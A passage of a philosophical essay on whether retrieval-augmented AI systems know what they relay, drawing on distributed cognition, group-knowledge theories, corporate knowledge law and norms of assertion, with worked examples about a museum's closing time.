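An airliner's wings are shaped for fast flight, so to land, the crew slows the plane and extends slats and flaps, movable panels that keep the wings producing lift at low speed. Each panel setting has a minimum safe speed that depends on the plane's weight, and flying slower risks a sudden loss of height near the ground. In *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds*, Hutchins traces these speeds through the cockpit of an MD-80, a mid-sized jet. About half an hour before landing, one pilot reads the plane's weight from a display, opens a booklet to the card for that weight and reads out the speeds. Both pilots then mark those speeds by sliding small markers, called speed bugs, along the rims of their airspeed dials. At 122,000 pounds, the markers go at 227, 177, 152 and 128 knots.

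| Where the speeds are | What is there | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Booklet of cards | Speeds for every landing weight | The working life of the plane |
| Card left open in view | The weight the crew chose, with its speeds | The rest of the flight |
| Spoken words | Each speed as a pilot reads it out | Seconds |
| Markers on both dials | Speeds as positions around the rim | This approach |
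| The pilots' memories | Whatever each pilot retains | Unknown |

As the plane slows, the needle on the dial approaches a marker, and the pilot who is flying calls for the next panel setting. The pilot compares two positions and doesn't have to recall any numbers. Hutchins objects to calling the markers memory aids because they don't improve the pilots' memories. They let the crew and its instruments do the job in a way that demands less memory. Another marker, which is orange, shows the target speed for landing, and the pilot who isn't flying must call out any deviation of more than five knots. The base of this marker is about ten knots wide, so if the needle points anywhere at it, the pilot can see without subtracting that the speed is within five knots of the target. Nobody planned this match, and the engineer who wrote the specifications for a similar dial told Hutchins that they don't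 state how wide the base should be.

Hutchins concludes that the whole cockpit, people and instruments together, is the right unit for explaining how crews fly at the correct speeds. A complete theory of human memory would explain why pilots need cards and markers but not how those aids work. A RAG system has a similar structure. Its external store resembles the booklet of cards, and putting a passage in the model's context resembles opening the booklet at one card.

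*Cognition in the Wild* (Hutchins, 1995) takes the same approach to the team that plots a navy ship's position near land. Observers sight landmarks and report their bearings, a recorder writes these down, and a plotter draws them as lines on a chart. Seifert and Hutchins found in *Learning from Error* that an observer may treat a bearing as three digits on a scale, without thinking about the direction they stand for, which the plotter then has to recover. Two lines would fix the position, but the plotter always draws three. These form a small triangle, and a wrong bearing makes it larger. Seifert and Hutchins saw these teams make surprisingly many errors but catch nearly all of them before they affected the final result.

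### Shared work and shared knowledge

These studies show that people and instruments can share the processing needed for a task, but not that the whole team knows anything beyond what its members know. Hutchins calls the cockpit process "memory" because the crew creates a representation, saves it and uses it to organise its later actions. This definition doesn't mention belief or truth. In his examples, somebody also knows the result. Either pilot can read the speeds from the card, and the plotter knows where the ship is.

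Pritchard (2022), in *Socially Extended Scientific Knowledge*, distinguishes three kinds of social knowledge:

- *Socially facilitated knowledge*: a scientist accepts a colleague's report of how an instrument is calibrated, and would notice an obvious mistake. She knows the reading through testimony.
- *Socially extended knowledge*: two scientists have worked together so closely, with constant feedback, that one's work has become part of the other's thinking. The knower is still an individual.
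- *Distributed knowledge*: the group knows something as a group and, in the most interesting cases, none of its members knows it.

Only distributed knowledge requires a group agent with beliefs. Pritchard doesn't rule out distributed knowledge, but he wants its defenders to show why the other two kinds aren't enough. The sociologist Karin Knorr-Cetina described huge physics experiments in which no individual has overall responsibility. Pritchard replies that we can still describe what such a team knows in terms of individual physicists who rely heavily on one another. He also draws on K. Brad Wray's objection that when a scientist turns out to have falsified results, her colleagues blame her and not the team, which suggests that individuals were responsible.

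Pritchard's challenge is easier to meet when the parts are software. He can explain away a team's knowledge by appealing to what its members know, but a retriever or a database isn't an agent and has no knowledge of its own to replace the system's. Wray's point about blame also loses much of its force. Engineers can trace a wrong answer to the retriever without showing that it knew or believed anything, just as an optician can trace a misreading to someone's left eye without showing that the eye had beliefs. A pipeline built around one language model is more like a single thinker with parts than a research team. Theories of group knowledge apply more directly to a system of several models, each of which can have quasi-beliefs.

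### What it takes for a group to know something

On *summative* views, a group believes something if all or most of its members believe it. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert objected with the case of a college whose food committee and library committee have the same members. The members all believe that the students eat too much starch. The food committee may have a view on this, but the library committee has never discussed it and presumably has none.

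Gilbert's own account requires a *joint commitment*. The members openly express their readiness to accept a view as a body, and if one of them later contradicts it without explanation, the others are entitled to object. A committee can therefore hold a view that some members privately doubt. Wray objects that this describes accepting a claim for practical purposes, which people can do at will, rather than believing it. The account also fits AI systems poorly. Several models can exchange messages and settle on nine as the museum's closing time, but it is doubtful that they would then have obligations to one another. The staff of the company that runs the assistant can make such a commitment, for instance by adopting official opening hours for its partner museums. On Gilbert's account, the company is therefore a better candidate for a group knower than its software.

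Alexander Bird considers only what information does in a society and leaves out commitment. In his main example, Dr N. publishes a discovery in a little-read field. Some years later, when Dr N. has died and everyone who read the paper has died or forgotten it, Professor O. finds it through an index, and the discovery becomes widely known. Bird argues that the discovery was part of scientific knowledge throughout, even when no living person believed it. On his account, a community's knowledge comes from a system that produces statements, has ways of making them likely to be true, and makes them available for further research and action. In science, journals, referees and indexes do these jobs.

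By this standard, a carefully checked database entry about a museum would count as known even if nobody ever fetched it, which brings back cognitive bloat for communities. Lackey objects that knowledge should be able to guide what the knower does. If a forgotten paper had shown a common medicine to be dangerous, doctors would have gone on prescribing it, and the community could not have acted on the finding. Bird could reply that people also fail to act on things they know but don't recall at the time, and that Professor O. did eventually use the paper. But the paper affected research only because she found it and came to believe it, and we can explain that without saying that anyone knew the result before then.

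For software, Lackey's objection leads back to the test that separates having a belief from being disposed to form one. Information passes this test if it would affect the system's answers and actions without someone first having to look for it. An entry in a database that the assistant never searches fails, however carefully someone checked it.

### Votes that contradict each other

Some systems put the same question to several models and return the majority answer. Suppose a museum is open until nine only if tonight is a late night on its timetable and it has no private function booked. Three models judge both points and draw the conclusion correctly from their own judgements:

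| | Is tonight a late night on the timetable? | Is the museum free of private functions? | Is it open until nine? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model B | Yes | No | No |
| Model C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | **No** |

Each model's views are consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Legal scholars noticed this problem in courts with several judges, and the philosopher Philip Pettit named the general version the *discursive dilemma*. He and Christian List proved in 2002 that no voting rule can always avoid it while accepting any combination of individually consistent views, giving all voters equal weight and treating all questions alike.

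Engineers have to give up one of these conditions. They can have the models vote only on the premises and let a program draw the conclusion, or have them vote only on the conclusion. The better choice depends on which premises are true. Suppose each model judges each premise correctly 80% of the time, and errors are independent. If both premises are true, a single model reaches the right conclusion 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8). Three models voting on the conclusion get it right 70% of the time, and voting on the premises raises this to 80%. If tonight is a late night but the museum has a function booked, the right answer is no, and voting on the conclusion is slightly more accurate, at 93% against 91%.

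A right answer may still rest on a wrong premise. When a function is booked, a vote on the premises gets at least one premise wrong but still leads to the right answer about 10% of the time. In those cases the system is right partly by luck and doesn't know the answer. If the models vote on the premises, engineers can at least inspect which ones the majority accepted, which they can't do if the models vote only on the conclusion.

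With three premises, the system can give an answer that none of its models accepts. Suppose the museum must also have enough staff to stay open. If each model rejects a different premise, every premise still gets two votes out of three. A program that combines these results will answer that the museum is open until nine, although all three models would have answered no. Pettit uses such cases to argue that a group that keeps its judgements consistent can have a mind of its own. We can accept that the system has a quasi-belief that none of its models shares without going that far. If the premises are true and the models judge such premises reliably, the system also has a fair claim to know the answer.

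Models trained on much the same text tend to make the same mistakes, so a vote among three of them may be little more reliable than one model's answer. Letting the models read one another's answers before voting can make this worse. When Hutchins simulated communities of small neural networks, he similarly found that more communication did not always improve results.

### A conclusion that no component draws

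Suppose a travel company's events database records a private function at the museum on Friday 27 November. Its document store contains the museum's hire terms, under which the museum closes to the public at six on the day of a function. A user asks whether the museum is open until nine that evening. The retriever returns only the timetable, which lists closing time as nine, and the model answers yes. The database record and the hire terms together imply that the museum closes to the public at six, but no component combined them.

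Computer scientists who study networks have a formal way of combining what separate parts hold. Let *F* mean that there is a function tonight, and *R* that functions close the museum at six. There are four possible situations. The events database rules out those without *F*, and the document store rules out those without *R*. Pooling them leaves only the situations that neither rules out:

{*F* and *R*, *F* and not-*R*} ∩ {*F* and *R*, not-*F* and *R*} = {*F* and *R*}

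In the only situation left, the museum closes at six. Logicians would say that the two stores together have "distributed knowledge" of this. They use the phrase for whatever follows from the pooled information, whether or not anyone has drawn the conclusion. This notion is much weaker than Pritchard's. Anyone who wrote down the axioms of arithmetic would, in this sense, know every theorem that follows from them. The travel assistant sends its user to a closed museum, so by Lackey's test it doesn't know that the museum closes at six.

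American courts have faced the same problem with companies. In a 1987 case, the Bank of New England had failed to report large cash withdrawals by a customer who presented several cheques at once, each for less than the $10,000 reporting threshold. The trial judge told the jury that the bank knew whatever its employees knew between them, even if each knew only part of it. The appeals court approved this rule, which is called the *collective knowledge doctrine*. *Functional Corporate Knowledge* (Diamantis, 2019) explains that most federal appeals courts instead require prosecutors to find a single employee with all the knowledge needed for a conviction.

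With software components in place of employees, the travel company would not have known about the early closing under the single-employee rule, but probably would have under the collective doctrine. Diamantis thinks both rules go wrong because they ignore the difference between information and knowledge. In his example, people who are handed $1.61, $2.37 and $0.96 have all the information they need to tell whether they have at least five dollars, but most don't know until they add the amounts and get $4.94. If courts never combine information, companies can avoid knowledge by spreading facts thinly among their staff, but always combining it risks punishing companies that were merely careless.

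Diamantis proposes a sliding test with two factors. *Effort* is how much work it takes to manage the information, and *obviousness* is how well comparable companies would have done with the same information. If a second search would have taken almost no effort and rival travel assistants routinely check for private functions, both facts would count towards saying that the company knew about the early closing. The proposal makes sense as legal policy because it rewards companies for connecting their records. It is less convincing as a theory of knowledge, since a company could start to "know" about the closing when its rivals improved their software, even if its own stayed the same.

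### A formula for corporate knowledge

Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, tries to measure what a company knows by how quickly and reliably it can find something out. For each method of answering a question, the formula combines three error rates, for retrieving documents, generating an answer and verifying it:

ε<sub>total</sub> = 1 − (1 − ε<sub>retrieval</sub>)(1 − ε<sub>generation</sub>)(1 − ε<sub>verification</sub>)

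The method's score then falls with the time *T* it takes, relative to a reference time τ:

score = (1 − ε<sub>total</sub>) / (1 + *T*/τ)

The company counts as knowing the answer if its best available method scores at least θ, a threshold that depends on the legal context. Suppose retrieval fails 5% of the time, generation 4% and verification 2%, and the method takes two seconds with a reference time of ten. The score is 0.95 × 0.96 × 0.98 / (1 + 2/10), or about 0.74. This is above the threshold of 0.7 that Perrier uses in a simulation, so the company counts as knowing the answer.

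Perrier links the scores to existing legal categories. A company has *actual knowledge* only if it ran a sufficiently good method, and *constructive knowledge* if it could have run one but didn't. It is *wilfully blind* if it deliberately avoided an easy and reliable check. The travel company never combined its two records, so at most it had constructive knowledge of the early closing, meaning it ought to have known.

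The formula has serious weaknesses because it treats speed as part of knowledge. In the simulation, two imaginary companies searched 62 invented documents. On one task, the company with old software found everything it needed without error, but its search took 5.9 seconds and scored 0.63, so it didn't count as knowing what it had correctly found. The scores imply a reference time of ten seconds, so a perfect search must finish within about 4.3 seconds to count as knowledge, while an instant search could be wrong 30% of the time and still count.

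Checking answers can only lower the score. If the travel company removed the verification step from the example above, its score would rise from 0.74 to 0.76, even if the search took just as long. The formula ignores errors that a later step catches, although verification is meant to catch them and doing so made the navigation teams reliable. The formula also assumes that the three kinds of error are independent, as Perrier acknowledges. This assumption will often fail, because a model that receives no useful passage is probably more likely to make something up.

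Perrier leaves the threshold and the reference time for courts and regulators to set. A deeper problem is that the score measures how good a method is, not what the method found. In one of Perrier's examples, a reliable monitoring system detects that a medical device fails more often than it should. Perrier says this gives the claim that the device is safe a low score. But the formula would give the reliable system a high score whatever it detected, and it doesn't require the claim to be true, so a company could count as knowing that a faulty device was safe.

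### The conversation or the whole system

If the company is too large to be the knower in most museum cases, the remaining candidates are the bare model, the conversation and the deployed system. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, explain why Chalmers rejects several candidates for the entity a user talks to. The model's weights don't change during a conversation, and they produce very different behaviour in different conversations. A particular piece of hardware is ruled out too, because computers in New York may process one message and computers in Texas the next, while a single chip serves many users at once. A *virtual instance* is one model running one conversation, wherever the hardware is. But some products switch models partway through a conversation, and users don't seem to be talking to someone new after the switch.

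Chalmers's answer is the *thread*, a series of processing steps, each receiving the conversation so far from the one before. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes him describing this link as roughly one of memory. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* reports that Chalmers compares the thread to an Amazon shopping cart, which also depends on many machines around the world.

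The philosopher Jonathan Birch considers the lasting conversation partner an illusion, because only a written record connects one step to the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the steps are also connected inside the network, because a model processing each fragment of text draws on internal vectors it computed for earlier fragments. In the model Llama 3 70B, the prediction at the 101st fragment draws on 64,000 such connections (8 × 80 × 100), each carrying 128 numbers. They think this favours the virtual instance over the thread, even when a product switches models. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, instead hold that beliefs belong to a character that emerges between the user and the models, so the character can survive a change of model. Congdon doubts that threads have much unity, since one could in principle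 switch models at every word and still get coherent text.

The choice between these views matters little for the museum question. If the museum's page is in the context, the museum's closing time is available to whichever model writes the next word. The thread is therefore a good candidate for knowing what is in the context, but it doesn't include work that other software does after the model finishes writing.

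Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist, argued in 2022 that the word "belief" is a poor fit for a bare model. When asked who first walked on the Moon, such a model in effect answers a question about which words are likely to come next. Shanahan holds that having beliefs requires being able to revise them in response to evidence from the world. A bare model can't do this, but a larger system built around it may be able to, especially if it can observe the world and act in it. This is a reason to prefer the deployed system to the bare model, since the system can fetch the museum's page again and change its answer. It is a weaker reason to prefer the system to the thread, whose answer can also change when a new page enters the context.

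The case for attributing knowledge to the whole system is strongest when no component has the complete answer. Suppose the model identifies the museum and writes a sentence with a blank for the closing time. A database returns "21:00" for that museum and date, and a simple program fills in the blank. The model never receives the time, the database doesn't contain the question, and the program only copies characters. Similarly, the navy's observers can report three digits without thinking of a direction. Yet the user reads a true sentence produced by a reliable process, and if the museum changes its hours, the entry and the answer change too. Almost any theory that allows such systems to know things implies that the deployed system knows the museum is open until nine.

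This system differs from the travel assistant in the private-function case because its parts are connected so that the information shapes the answer. No component has to hold the whole answer, but the components must reliably combine what they hold. The result can seem strange to the user. The model's context will contain only the version with the blank unless the software copies the finished sentence back into it. If the user then asks whether nine is late enough to see the whole collection, the deployed system knows when the museum closes, but the model writing the reply can get the closing time only from the user's question.

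## What a system may assert when it relays retrieved content

A system that gets a museum's closing time from a database may know when the museum closes, but the user sees only the sentence "It closes at nine." Philosophers call a plain claim like this an *assertion*, and they disagree about what a speaker needs to make one properly. The best-known answer is that the speaker must know the claim is true, though many philosophers think this demands too much.

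### The knowledge norm

Timothy Williamson's *knowledge norm of assertion* is the rule that one must assert something only if one knows it. He takes the rule to be part of what assertion is, much as the rules of chess are part of what chess is. In his view, someone who asserts something without knowing it lacks the authority to do so. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* sets out the main evidence for the rule, which comes from how people talk.

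"How do you know?" is nearly always a fair response to an assertion, even if the speaker never mentioned knowing anything. If she replies "I don't" or "Well, I think so", her listeners will conclude that she has withdrawn the claim. Similarly, when a visitor asks whether the museum is open, someone who can't tell him answers "I don't know", although the question was about the museum, not her knowledge.

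Lotteries provide further evidence for the knowledge norm. If Miriam has one ticket out of 2,000 in a fair lottery, the chance that it will lose is 99.95%. Yet many people find it wrong to tell her flatly, before the draw, that it will lose. The norm explains this if nobody can know the result in advance. It also implies that a high probability of being right does not by itself entitle anyone to assert something.

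G. E. Moore noticed that "Dogs bark, but I don't know that they do" is absurd to say, although it could be true. One explanation is that asserting something presents the speaker as knowing it, so she denies in the second half of the sentence what she conveyed in the first.

The norm is strict because nobody can know something false. If a receptionist reads out tonight's closing time from the museum's own up-to-date page, and the time is wrong because of a typing error she could not have spotted, she has broken the norm. Defenders reply that she has a good excuse, and that only someone who has broken a rule needs an excuse. Critics object that this gives "proper" two meanings, since her assertion is both reasonable and forbidden.

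### Weaker norms

Under Lackey's *reasonable-belief norm*, the receptionist's assertion is proper. The norm requires only that it be reasonable for the speaker to believe what she asserts, even if the claim is false and she doesn't believe it. A *belief norm* requires her to believe it. Mandelkern and Dorst (2022), in *Assertion is Weak*, defend a belief norm that is more permissive than it sounds, because they think belief requires little confidence.

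In one of their examples, Liam is 55% confident that his friend John will bring Indian food to dinner. If someone asks what John will bring, it sounds ordinary for Liam to answer, "He'll bring Indian." They even accept "It'll be Claire" as an answer to who will win a lottery in which Claire holds a quarter of the tickets and everyone else holds one. On their account, speakers balance accuracy against informativeness, so a specific answer can be worth giving even when it is probably wrong.

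They also reply to Williamson's evidence. A contestant on a game show admits she doesn't know when the Seven Years' War began, but the host tells her to guess, and she answers, "The war started in 1760." It would be silly to ask her how she knows. She also can't combine her two remarks into "The war started in 1760, but I don't know whether it did", although each was fine by itself. A ban on asserting what one doesn't know can't explain why her answer is acceptable and the combined sentence isn't, because it would forbid both.

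"Miriam lost, but I wouldn't bet my life that she lost" sounds odd too, yet hardly anyone thinks people should assert only what they would stake their lives on. Mandelkern and Dorst suggest that a speaker must act as if she were certain during the assertion, whatever she admits before or afterwards. They concede they can't explain why such a rule would exist.

A defender of the knowledge norm can call the contestant's answer a guess and Liam's a prediction. An answer to the museum question should be neither, since the hours are already set and the user will act on the answer. Mandelkern and Dorst discuss a very similar case in a footnote, where someone who urgently needs to deposit a cheque asks whether the bank is open. A speaker who isn't sure shouldn't answer "It's open", but "I think it's open" is fine. They explain that "I think" conveys that the speaker doesn't know, whereas the flat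 answer leaves open that she does. So the two sides agree on what an unsure assistant should say about the museum, although they disagree about why.

Goldberg's view also fits this case. He thinks the standard for assertion depends on what speaker and hearer can reasonably expect of each other, given what the hearer needs and how good the available information is. Museums publish their hours, so when an assistant states them without hedging, a user can expect it to have done more than guess.

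### Asserting without belief and at second hand

Lackey's argument against the knowledge norm relies on the example of Stella, a teacher who rejects evolution because of her faith but teaches it because she recognises that the scientific evidence strongly supports it. Lackey calls this a *selfless assertion*. Stella seems to do nothing wrong, but if knowing something requires believing it, she asserts what she doesn't know.

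In *Selfless Assertions and the Knowledge Norm*, Tebben examines several replies, including two from the philosopher John Turri. Turri found that people who read such stories mostly thought the speaker believed her own words, even when the story stated that she didn't. Tebben answers that readers who reject part of a story can't settle what would follow if it were true. Turri also suggests that Stella speaks for her school, as an advertising copywriter speaks for a toothpaste company. Tebben responds with the case of Bruno, whose depression makes him believe that his life will be miserable. After considering his loving family and stable job, Bruno tells his wife that he has a happy future, and he speaks only for himself. Tebben instead tries to save the knowledge norm by arguing that knowledge requires commitment to a claim's truth, not belief in it.

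A model can be in a position like Stella's. Suppose its weights encode the museum's closing time as six, but it reads the museum's current page, which lists nine, and answers "nine". If it gives that answer because the page is better evidence, the answer resembles a selfless assertion. If it does so only because it was instructed to answer from retrieved text, the answer lacks what made Stella's assertion acceptable, since the model would have relayed a false page just as readily.

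Lackey uses another case to argue that even knowledge isn't always enough for assertion. While Matilda, an experienced oncologist, has a day off, a competent medical student named Nancy reviews a patient's scans. Before the appointment, Nancy has time to tell Matilda only that the diagnosis is pancreatic cancer, and Matilda tells the patient he has it. Her knowledge is *second-hand*, because it comes entirely from Nancy, and *isolated*, because she knows almost nothing else that bears on the diagnosis. Lackey accepts that Matilda knows but thinks she should not have asserted the diagnosis, because an oncologist should be able to give her patient some of the reasons for it. Carter and Gordon (2011), in *Norms of Assertion*, argue that such cases call for a kind of understanding, not just more evidence.

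Systems that relay documents are often in Matilda's position. The retriever may supply a single passage that contains a conclusion but none of the data behind it, and the model can restate that conclusion as fluently as a specialist. If the user asks for reasons, the model may produce some from its weights, but these need not be the reasons that persuaded the passage's author. Concealing the source makes the problem worse. The model behind Digital Andy was instructed not to mention its retrieval, so users would have had trouble telling relayed sentences from the model's own.

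Bird and Hills (2024), in *Expert Assertion and Knowledge*, reject Lackey's verdict. They describe a laboratory that sends a haematologist the underlying data only when a blood test is hard to interpret. For straightforward tests it sends just the result, because interpreting the data herself would waste her time and lead to the same result. She can surely tell a patient, on the laboratory's word, that he is anaemic. Bird and Hills argue that medicine and science depend on such division of labour and could not work if experts had to assess all the evidence themselves.

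Bird and Hills attribute the appeal of Lackey's examples to what the audience has asked for. In one example, a NASA manager who has neglected his duties testifies to a congressional committee about why the space shuttle Challenger broke up, repeating what a co-worker told him that morning. The committee may feel cheated, but Bird and Hills think this is because it invited him to apply his own expertise to that question. In their variation, an engineer testifying about the design of a nuclear power station cites the same cause of the shuttle disaster, also on her colleagues' word, and nobody has grounds for complaint.

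This explanation works well for AI systems. Someone who asks when a museum closes wants the published time, and an assistant that relays it accurately has done all she asked. But someone who describes a lump and asks whether it is dangerous may expect an assessment of her own case, and a sentence from a health website, reworded to address her, would look like one. Naming the website would correct that impression. Similarly, Matilda could have avoided most or all of Lackey's criticism by telling her patient that a colleague had reviewed his scans and made the diagnosis.

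### Whether AI systems assert at all

These norms apply directly to a system only if its sentences are assertions. Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue in *AI assertion* that an entity can make assertions only if its outputs have the function of describing things and the agents it interacts with can sanction it. The outputs of a model trained only to predict text lack this function. Further training for correctness, or for *groundedness* in supplied sources, may provide it, but they argue that the model still can't be sanctioned.

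If training for groundedness gives the sentence "The museum closes at nine" the function of matching whatever the retrieved page states, the sentence may serve as a description of the page, even though its words are about the museum. A user who takes it as a description of the museum would read more into it than the training aimed for.

Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, explain that a speaker is open to sanction in Butlin and Viebahn's sense only if others keep track of its credibility, it is sensitive to this, and losing credibility is bad for it. Users can keep track of how reliable a chatbot is, and training on human ratings may make a model sensitive to such judgements. But Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think that current models have interests that a loss of credibility could harm. They compare these models to a thermometer that has a button for reporting wrong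 readings and recalibrates itself after enough reports. People can track the thermometer's accuracy and it responds to their reports, but it doesn't seem to assert anything about the temperature.

Almotahari (2025) would deny that an informative function is enough for assertion. In *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, he argues that assertions normally transmit knowledge because the speaker considers the hearer's purpose and cares about getting things right for her. He calls this attitude *discursive respect* and holds that we owe respect in return to anyone who has it for us. He thinks we owe current models no such respect, and concludes that they lack discursive respect for us and so can't assert. But someone who is unsure whether models have any regard for their users may be just as unsure what users owe models, and the argument won't settle the matter for them.

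Williams and Bayne criticise how Butlin and Viebahn apply the sanction requirement. When someone asks a toddler what she did today and she answers "zoo!", losing credibility would hardly harm her, yet she is doing something close to asserting. Williams and Bayne call this *proto-assertion*, because she has some of the relevant abilities only in part. They think chatbots are proto-asserters too. Chatbots can defend, explain and retract their claims, and many seem to have at least a partial understanding of the words they use.

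In *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, Mallory (2023) accepts that chatbot output is literally meaningless, because on leading theories of meaning, words mean something only if a speaker has certain intentions, follows conventions or stands in the right causal relation to the world. Mallory proposes that users engage in make-believe, treating the chatbot as a character who speaks. People can learn real facts this way, just as they can learn where the town of Crotone is by imagining Italy as a boot and looking at its arch. Williams and Bayne object that, on this view, there is no deep difference between a chatbot and a calculator.

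Another possibility is that the operator makes the assertion and the system is only its *proxy*. In an example from the philosopher Philip Nickel, a father sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour, and the request she voices is his. Williams and Bayne reply that a general-purpose chatbot usually has no one in the father's role, because no person chooses or approves its sentences. The view works better for an organisation that endorses everything its software produces, such as a police department that uses software to issue traffic fines.

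Williams and Bayne report a further problem, raised by Butlin and Viebahn. A proxy that reads out a script asserts nothing itself, but one that is free to choose its words makes its own assertions about what the principal believes, and would have to meet the ordinary requirements for assertion. A system that inserts "21:00" from the museum's database into a fixed sentence on the museum's website is close to reading a script. In that case the knowledge norm applies to the museum, which makes the assertion and presumably knows its own hours. If a travel company's assistant produces the same sentence and the company endorses it, the company makes the assertion and may not know whether it is true.

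If the output is only assertion-like and nobody takes responsibility for it, the norm may place no duty on the system. But users will still act on a flat statement without checking it. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, proposes that we model AI systems as human testifiers when we ask whether to rely on them, without claiming that they literally testify. We can ask whether a person whose only information was the same page could properly have said "It closes at nine". Engineers can use the answer as a design standard, which the people who build and deploy the system have a duty to meet. The comparison is limited because a person would probably see the date on the page, whereas software may have removed it before the text reached the model.

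### Three ways to relay a closing time

Suppose a search finds one page on the museum's website, dated last year, that gives nine as the closing time. The page is *current* if the museum has kept those hours, and *stale* if it now closes at six. Nothing else in the context shows which is the case. The table assumes that the system can assert things and quasi-believes each answer it gives.

| Answer | Page | Is it true? | Knowledge norm | Belief norm | Reasonable-belief norm |
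|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It closes at nine" | Current | Yes | Doubtful | Allowed | Doubtful |
| "It closes at nine" | Stale | No | Forbidden | Allowed | Doubtful |
| "The museum's site says nine" | Current | Yes | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| "The museum's site says nine" | Stale | Yes | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| "I found one page, from last year, that says nine" | Current | Yes | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
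| "I found one page, from last year, that says nine" | Stale | Yes | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

The norms differ only on the flat answer. If the page is stale, the answer is false, so the knowledge norm forbids it. If the page is current, the answer is true, but the page could easily have been out of date, so the system may be right only by luck. The belief and reasonable-belief norms give the same result in both cases, because the system's beliefs and evidence are the same.

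The flat answer is more reasonable the less often museums change their hours. If one in ten changed them each year, a year-old page would still be right 90% of the time, and a three-year-old page 73% of the time (0.9<sup>3</sup>). Lackey's norm might allow a flat answer at 90%. The knowledge norm probably wouldn't if this rate were the system's only reason to think the hours were unchanged, since even a 99.95% chance of being right is not enough in the lottery case.

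Attribution satisfies all three norms by changing what the claim is about. "The museum's site says nine" is a claim about a website, so it can be checked by looking at the site. It remains true if the museum has changed its hours without updating the page. If the system's attributions are accurate, it also has a good answer to "How do you know?", because it has just retrieved the page.

When a user asks what time a museum closes and the assistant answers "The museum's site says nine", it asserts only what the site says, but it also suggests that the museum closes at nine. The philosopher Paul Grice called this kind of suggestion *implicature*. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion*, someone asks where John spends the summer and gets the answer "Somewhere in Canada". This suggests that the speaker doesn't know where in Canada, because a helpful speaker would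 have been more specific if she could. Similarly, the user will assume that the assistant mentioned the site because it answers her question, and that it would have mentioned the page's age if that were a reason for doubt. If the page is out of date, the assistant's answer is still true, but the user may arrive after closing time.

An assistant that says "I found one page, from last year, that lists the museum's closing time as nine" gives the user the reason for doubt, so she can decide whether to phone. If the museum had updated the page this morning, "I found one page that lists nine" would mislead her by suggesting uncertainty where there was hardly any. An assistant that speaks for the museum should simply say "We close at nine", since attributing the hours to the museum's site would make it sound as if the museum doubted them.

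A general notice that the assistant can make mistakes is no substitute for this detail. Mandelkern and Dorst point out that the game show contestant could give her date and then add separately that it was only her best guess. Her remark applies to one claim, but users can't tell from a notice under every answer which answers rest on a page from last year.

### Requiring a certificate

Jülich (2026), in *Upholding Epistemic Agency*, proposes that in high-stakes matters, a system may flatly assert or deny a claim only if it can provide a certificate that the public can inspect and challenge. The certificate could be cited records together with a computation that others can audit. Without one, the system would have to return "Undetermined". The proposal draws on the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, who held that asserting a mathematical claim requires a construction that proves it.

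Jülich allows statistical estimates to form part of a certificate, but a high confidence score is not itself a certificate. He also argues that engineers can't make the system always give a verdict just by adjusting a setting. A system that answered yes or no to every question in its declared scope, with a sound certificate each time, would amount to a procedure for settling all those questions. Where no such procedure exists, the system must sometimes return "Undetermined".

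Under this scheme, "Asserted" means that a claim has enough support by a declared standard, not that it is true. If the standard for opening hours were an official page updated within the past month, a page updated yesterday with a typing error would certify the wrong closing time. The proposal is therefore closer to the reasonable-belief norm than to the knowledge norm, but it also requires that other people be able to check the reasons. The proposal would partly answer Lackey's complaint about Matilda if the certificate included the scan results, but a certificate containing only Nancy's verdict would give the patient no more of the reasons than Matilda could.

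Jülich limits the rule to matters such as health, liberty, legal status and public deliberation, so it would not normally cover a museum's hours. This limit is sensible, because "Undetermined" alone is a poor answer for someone deciding whether to go to the museum when the system has found a page that is probably still right. However, the scheme requires a reason with each "Undetermined". If the system explained that the only page it found was from last year and gave nine as the closing time, the user would learn as much as from the most detailed answer in the table.

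## Whether a model can report where its claims came from

"The museum's site says it closes at nine" is a claim about a website. If an assistant says "I got that from the museum's site", it makes a claim about how it produced its answer, which we can call a *source report*. Finding the same closing time on the site can't confirm the source report, because the assistant's answer may have come from the model's weights. To give reliable source reports, the model must be able to distinguish what it has just read from what it learned in training. Psychologists have studied a similar ability in people.

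### How people judge where a memory came from

*Source monitoring* is the ability to tell where a piece of information came from, such as whether one read it, heard it, inferred it or imagined it. *Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) sets out the standard account, in which a memory carries no label for its origin, so people judge the origin from the memory's features. The entry for *source monitoring framework* in Loterre, a database of scientific terms, lists the main features. Details of sight, place, time and feeling suggest that the person perceived the event, while traces of mental effort suggest that she imagined it. People also use general knowledge. For example, someone may conclude that she imagined a conversation because she has never met the other person.

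These features are only clues, so they mislead people in predictable ways. People can mistake a vividly imagined event for a real one, and a person who takes a pill every morning may remember taking today's when she only thought about taking it. An encyclopedia article also called *Source Monitoring* gives this everyday example, along with forgetting whether a story about an alien invasion came from a tabloid or a news magazine.

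Unlike people's memories, the text in a language model's context has labels, because the software marks which parts came from the user, a tool or the model. The weights have no such labels, because training doesn't record which document a fact, such as a museum's hours, came from. A model could therefore identify the origin of some information by checking the labels, but for the rest it would need to rely on clues, as people do.

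### Support, cause and report

People who ask whether an AI system's sources are sound may be asking whether the source supports the claim, whether it caused the system to make the claim, or whether the system truthfully reports which source it used. These questions can have different answers, as some possible responses to the museum question show.

| What happened | What the assistant reports | Does the page support the answer? | Did the page cause the answer? | Is the report true? |
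|---|---|---|---|---|
| The page gives nine, and the model takes the time from it | "From the museum's page" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The page gives nine, but the time comes from the weights | "From the museum's page" | Yes | No | No |
| The page gives nine, but the time comes from the weights | "From my training" | Yes | No | Yes |
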